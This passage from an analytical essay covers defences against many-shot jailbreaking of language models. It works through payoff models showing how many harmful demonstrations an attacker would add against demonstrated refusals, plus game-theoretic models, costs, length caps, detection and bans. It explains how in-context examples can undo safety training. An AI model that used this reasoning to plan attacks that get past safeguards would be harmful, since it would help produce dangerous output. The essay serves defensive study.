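Later test results are also mixed. In Chen and colleagues' averages, ICD reduced the success rate of 50 harmful demonstrations from 45.4% to 20.3%, slightly below PAIR's 21.5%, so the defence removed the lead that demonstrations had. SafeEnd had the opposite effect in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. On AdvBench with GPT-4o, Crescendo succeeded 100% of the time without a defence and many-shot jailbreaking 10.1%, but with SafeEnd the rates fell to 0% and 4.3%. An attacker who knew these figures would switch to demonstrations, but would succeed in only about one in 23 attempts. Wu, Zhang and colleagues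 (2026) reach a similar conclusion in general terms in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, where the best attacker uses whichever disguise a defender with a limited budget covers least.

The remaining claim is that attackers who already use demonstrations will add more. Whether doing so is worthwhile depends on the effort and money this takes and how much the attacker values success.

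### A worked example

The odds formula for shared prompts can be turned into a simple payoff model. This is an illustration with invented values, not a published result. A success is worth 100 to the attacker and each harmful demonstration costs 1. The weight on P_H stands for the chance of success, with λ = 0.001 and Δ = 2 as before. With h harmful demonstrations and s refusals, the expected payoff is

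100 / (1 + 999e^(−2(h − s))) − h.

| Harmful demonstrations | Success, no refusals | Payoff | Success, two refusals | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.9% | 70.9 | 5.2% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 95.7% | 90.7 | 28.8% | 23.8 |
| 6 | 99.4% | **93.4** | 74.9% | 68.9 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 92.9 | 95.7% | 88.7 |
| 8 | 100.0% | 92.0 | 99.4% | **91.4** |
| 9 | 100.0% | 91.0 | 99.9% | 90.9 |

Without refusals in the prompt, the attacker should stop at six demonstrations, because a seventh would raise the chance of success by only about half a percentage point, too little to justify adding it. With two refusals from the developer, the seventh demonstration adds 20.8 points and the eighth adds 3.7, so the attacker should use eight. The refusals therefore give the attacker a reason to add two more demonstrations, but they still reduce the attacker's payoff from 93.4 to 91.4.

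Each further refusal adds one demonstration to the best attack and lowers the attacker's payoff by one. The developer would need 94 refusals to make this attacker give up, because the best attack would then use 100 demonstrations, which is more than success is worth.

Attackers with less at stake give up much sooner. If each demonstration still subtracts 1 from the attacker's payoff, an attacker who values success at less than about 5.2 has no reason to add any, even without a defence. Two refusals raise that threshold to about 7.3. In this example, they would therefore deter someone who values success at 6 and would have attacked the undefended model, but they would only slightly hinder a determined attacker.

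The result also depends on demonstrations taking some effort to add. If they took none, the attacker would fill the available space whether or not the developer had added refusals, because every extra demonstration would help a little. The defence makes attackers add more demonstrations only when the effort is high enough for them to limit how many they use but low enough for the attack to remain worthwhile.

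The formula assumes that every demonstration is equally strong. If demonstrations had diminishing returns, the attacker would need to add more than one to offset each refusal, and would have reason to give up sooner.

### Game-theoretic models

ICD resembles a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) analyses such a game, in which effort reduces the attacker's payoff. The attacker searches for a vulnerability while the defender tries to find and fix it first. If the attacker finds it first, the exploit works until the defender fixes the vulnerability.

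The attacker's best effort is

a* = (1/r) [ √(vrm / (c_A μ)) − m ],

or zero if the expression in brackets is negative. Here m is the rate at which the defender finds vulnerabilities, μ is the rate of repair after a break-in, r is how productive the attacker's effort is, v is the value of the exploit per unit of time, and c_A is the cost of effort. The attacker gives up once mμ reaches vr/c_A.

With v = 16 and the other values except m set to 1, the formula gives these results:

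| Defender's discovery rate, m | Attacker's effort | Chance of a break-in | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 25% | 1 |
| 16 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

As the defence improves from 1 to 4, the attacker works harder but succeeds less often. Extra effort by attackers is therefore not a sign that a defence has backfired, as a common version of the incentive argument assumes. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, a better defence never raises the chance of a break-in. The formula also implies that effort rises only while that chance is above 50% and falls afterwards. In the payoff example, by contrast, the attacker adds more harmful demonstrations with each refusal, then abruptly stops altogether. The two models also describe different situations, because Majumdar and Chavan's attacker is looking for an unknown weakness, while somebody who uses demonstrations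 already knows what to try.

They also show that complete deterrence isn't always worthwhile for the defender. When the repair rate is fixed and existing defences are too weak to deter the attacker, it is worthwhile only if raising m by one unit costs no more than Lc_A/(2vr), where L is the defender's loss per unit of time. With the values in the table, that limit is L/32. If the cost is higher, the defender does better to accept some attacks. The same reasoning counts against using 94 refusals, because the developer would also have to include them in every honest customer's request.

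*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) proves that if the game counts only malicious requests, a defender can get the best possible score by refusing everything. A developer who measured only attack success could likewise keep adding refusals until the model was useless. The paper instead looks for the most helpful defender among those that never fail on a malicious request.

Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, treat jailbreaking as a game played over a whole conversation. Their attacker scores 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise, however much effort it takes, so the attacker never has a reason to save effort by trying less or giving up. To judge whether a blocked attack means much, they call a model's safety fragile if the model blocks one prompt but many similar prompts would succeed. Safety is fragile in the payoff example because,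 with two refusals in the prompt, four harmful demonstrations rarely succeed but eight almost always do.

The order of moves also changes the outcome. In *MAGIC* (2026), the attacker moves first, and a trained defender receives the attack before replying. At equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every prompt. This is unsurprising because the definition of equilibrium requires the defender to give its best reply to every possible prompt, and a refusal would normally count as safe. In ICD, the developer chooses the demonstrated refusals before any attack arrives, so they can't be adapted to it.

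### Who pays for the examples

The developer pays for safe demonstrations on every request, but harmful ones add tokens only to attacks. Suppose the shopping company handles a million requests a day and adds two 100-token refusals to each. It then processes an extra 200 million tokens a day. If 100 of the requests are attacks, and each attacker responds with two more demonstrations of 300 tokens each, the attackers add only 60,000 tokens in total. The company pays for those too, because a chat customer's messages go through its account. Only an API attacker pays for the extra text directly.

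This imbalance is less serious than it sounds, because two refusals slowed Vicuna's replies by only about 2%, which most developers could accept. Prompt caching can reduce the overhead further. The provider stores the model's intermediate calculations for an opening that many requests share, then reuses them, usually at a lower price per token. ICD's examples are fixed, so they are well suited to caching. SCR retrieves different examples for each query, and SafeEnd's refusal comes after the user's text, so neither can be part of a shared opening. An API attacker can also cache a fixed block of harmful demonstrations.

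Refusals also compare well with some other uses of computing power. A developer could have the model write several replies and send only the best-behaved one. Wolf and colleagues prove that this increases the attack length at which their theorem guarantees success by only (1/β) ln n, where n is the number of replies. With their estimate of β = 20 for Llama 2, writing sixteen replies instead of one adds about 0.14 of a sentence. By their estimates, each sentence of a preset prompt adds about 1.5 sentences. Both figures come from upper bounds, so real attacks may behave differently.

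Fine-tuning, by contrast, has a large upfront cost but adds none per request. It also requires access to the model's weights, which a company renting a model often lacks.

### Limits on length, detection and bans

A developer can make refusals more effective by limiting how much text users can send. In the payoff example, a cap of five harmful demonstrations does little alone, because five succeed 95.7% of the time against an undefended model. Two refusals without a cap also do little, because the attacker can use eight harmful demonstrations. Together, the cap and the two refusals limit the attacker's success rate to 28.8%. With four refusals and the same cap, even the best attack leaves the attacker worse off than not attacking. A cap like this would suit a shopping assistant, whose customers rarely need to paste in long texts, but it would make a coding or research assistant much less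 useful.

Even a 28.8% attack success rate is not very safe if the attacker can try again. If the attempts are independent, one in three or four succeeds on average. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (Millière, 2023) compares this to guessing passwords, where a tiny chance of success per attempt becomes near-certain success after enough attempts.

Detection can make both long prompts and repeated attempts harder for attackers to use. Eight invented exchanges in a row are easier to notice than six, so refusals may help a detector by forcing attackers to write more. But such a detector would also flag some dialogues pasted by honest users, and it would miss attacks padded with ordinary essays, like those Kim and colleagues tested.

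An account ban deters people only if they value the account and expect to lose it. Suppose the attacker values an account and a successful attack at 100 each, and the provider checks conversations afterwards. Against two refusals, the best attack is worth making unless the chance of a ban is above about 91%. If the provider checks before the reply goes out and blocks it, a 46% chance is enough to deter the attack, because the attacker loses both the answer and the account. Without the refusals, the figures would be 93% and 47%, so the refusals matter much less than the timing of the check. Where anyone can open a new account for free, the attacker loses almost nothing from a ban.

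### Whether the weakness can be removed

Millière, a philosopher at Macquarie University, argues that the underlying problem is in-context learning itself. If he is right, attackers would have a reason to add their own examples even if the developer supplied none, because the model would still learn from them.

He starts by arguing that in-context learning makes language models useful because a user can teach them a new task within a prompt. Developers also rely on it when they write system prompts to keep a model safe. He then adopts a version of the temporary fine-tuning account, based on research that suggests in-context learning works like gradient descent, the procedure used in training. He acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simple models.

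Millière argues that a little fine-tuning can undo safety training, citing a study in which fine-tuning on only 100 harmful questions and answers made a model give harmful replies in over 99% of tests. If examples in a prompt have an effect similar to fine-tuning, harmful ones should also be able to undo safety training, at least temporarily. Like Arora and colleagues, Millière thinks safety training leaves a model's harmful abilities largely intact, so an attacker can recover them.

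Better alignment then only means that the attacker needs a longer prompt, which longer context windows allow. Longer windows also give developers more room for guidance, but Millière still thinks the greater opportunity for attackers is a serious problem. When he wrote, GPT-4 accepted up to 32,000 tokens and Claude 2 up to 100,000, and some current models accept a million. He concludes that stopping these attacks without making models less useful is very hard. He also doubts that keeping a model's weights private will prevent misuse, because an attacker needs only API access.

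A conjecture by Wolf and colleagues supports part of this. They estimated that β, the strength of the evidence in each sentence of bad behaviour, was about five times as high in an aligned Llama 2 model as in the version before alignment training. Training may therefore make bad behaviour less likely at first (a smaller α) but make each sentence of an attack more effective. In their theorem, the attack length that suffices without a preset prompt depends on ln(1/α)/β, so the higher β could cancel some of the benefit of the smaller α.

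Millière's argument is weakest where it infers an unavoidable trade-off from a shared mechanism. A model can use the same mechanism for all examples and still learn less from some of them. The fine-tuned Llama model in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* resisted harmful examples but still learned from harmless ones. After fine-tuning, extra examples from one source of harmful answers made a harmful reply slightly less likely, so an attacker would have done better to leave them out. Extra examples from another source still helped the attacker, but only a little. These results come from one small model and attacks of at most 48 demonstrations, but they show that greater safety doesn't always require an equal loss of in-context learning.

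Training can change the attacker's decision without removing the effect completely. Suppose the model gives a user's examples only a tenth of their normal weight, so that w = 0.1 in the discount formula. In the payoff example, the best attack with no refusals then needs 49 demonstrations, and its payoff is about 45.8 instead of 93.4. Each refusal now requires ten more demonstrations from the attacker, so five refusals are enough to make the attacker give up, compared with 94 without the discount. Nobody has measured w for a real model, so five is only an illustration. But a developer's refusals could deter far more attackers if the model also learned less from users' examples.
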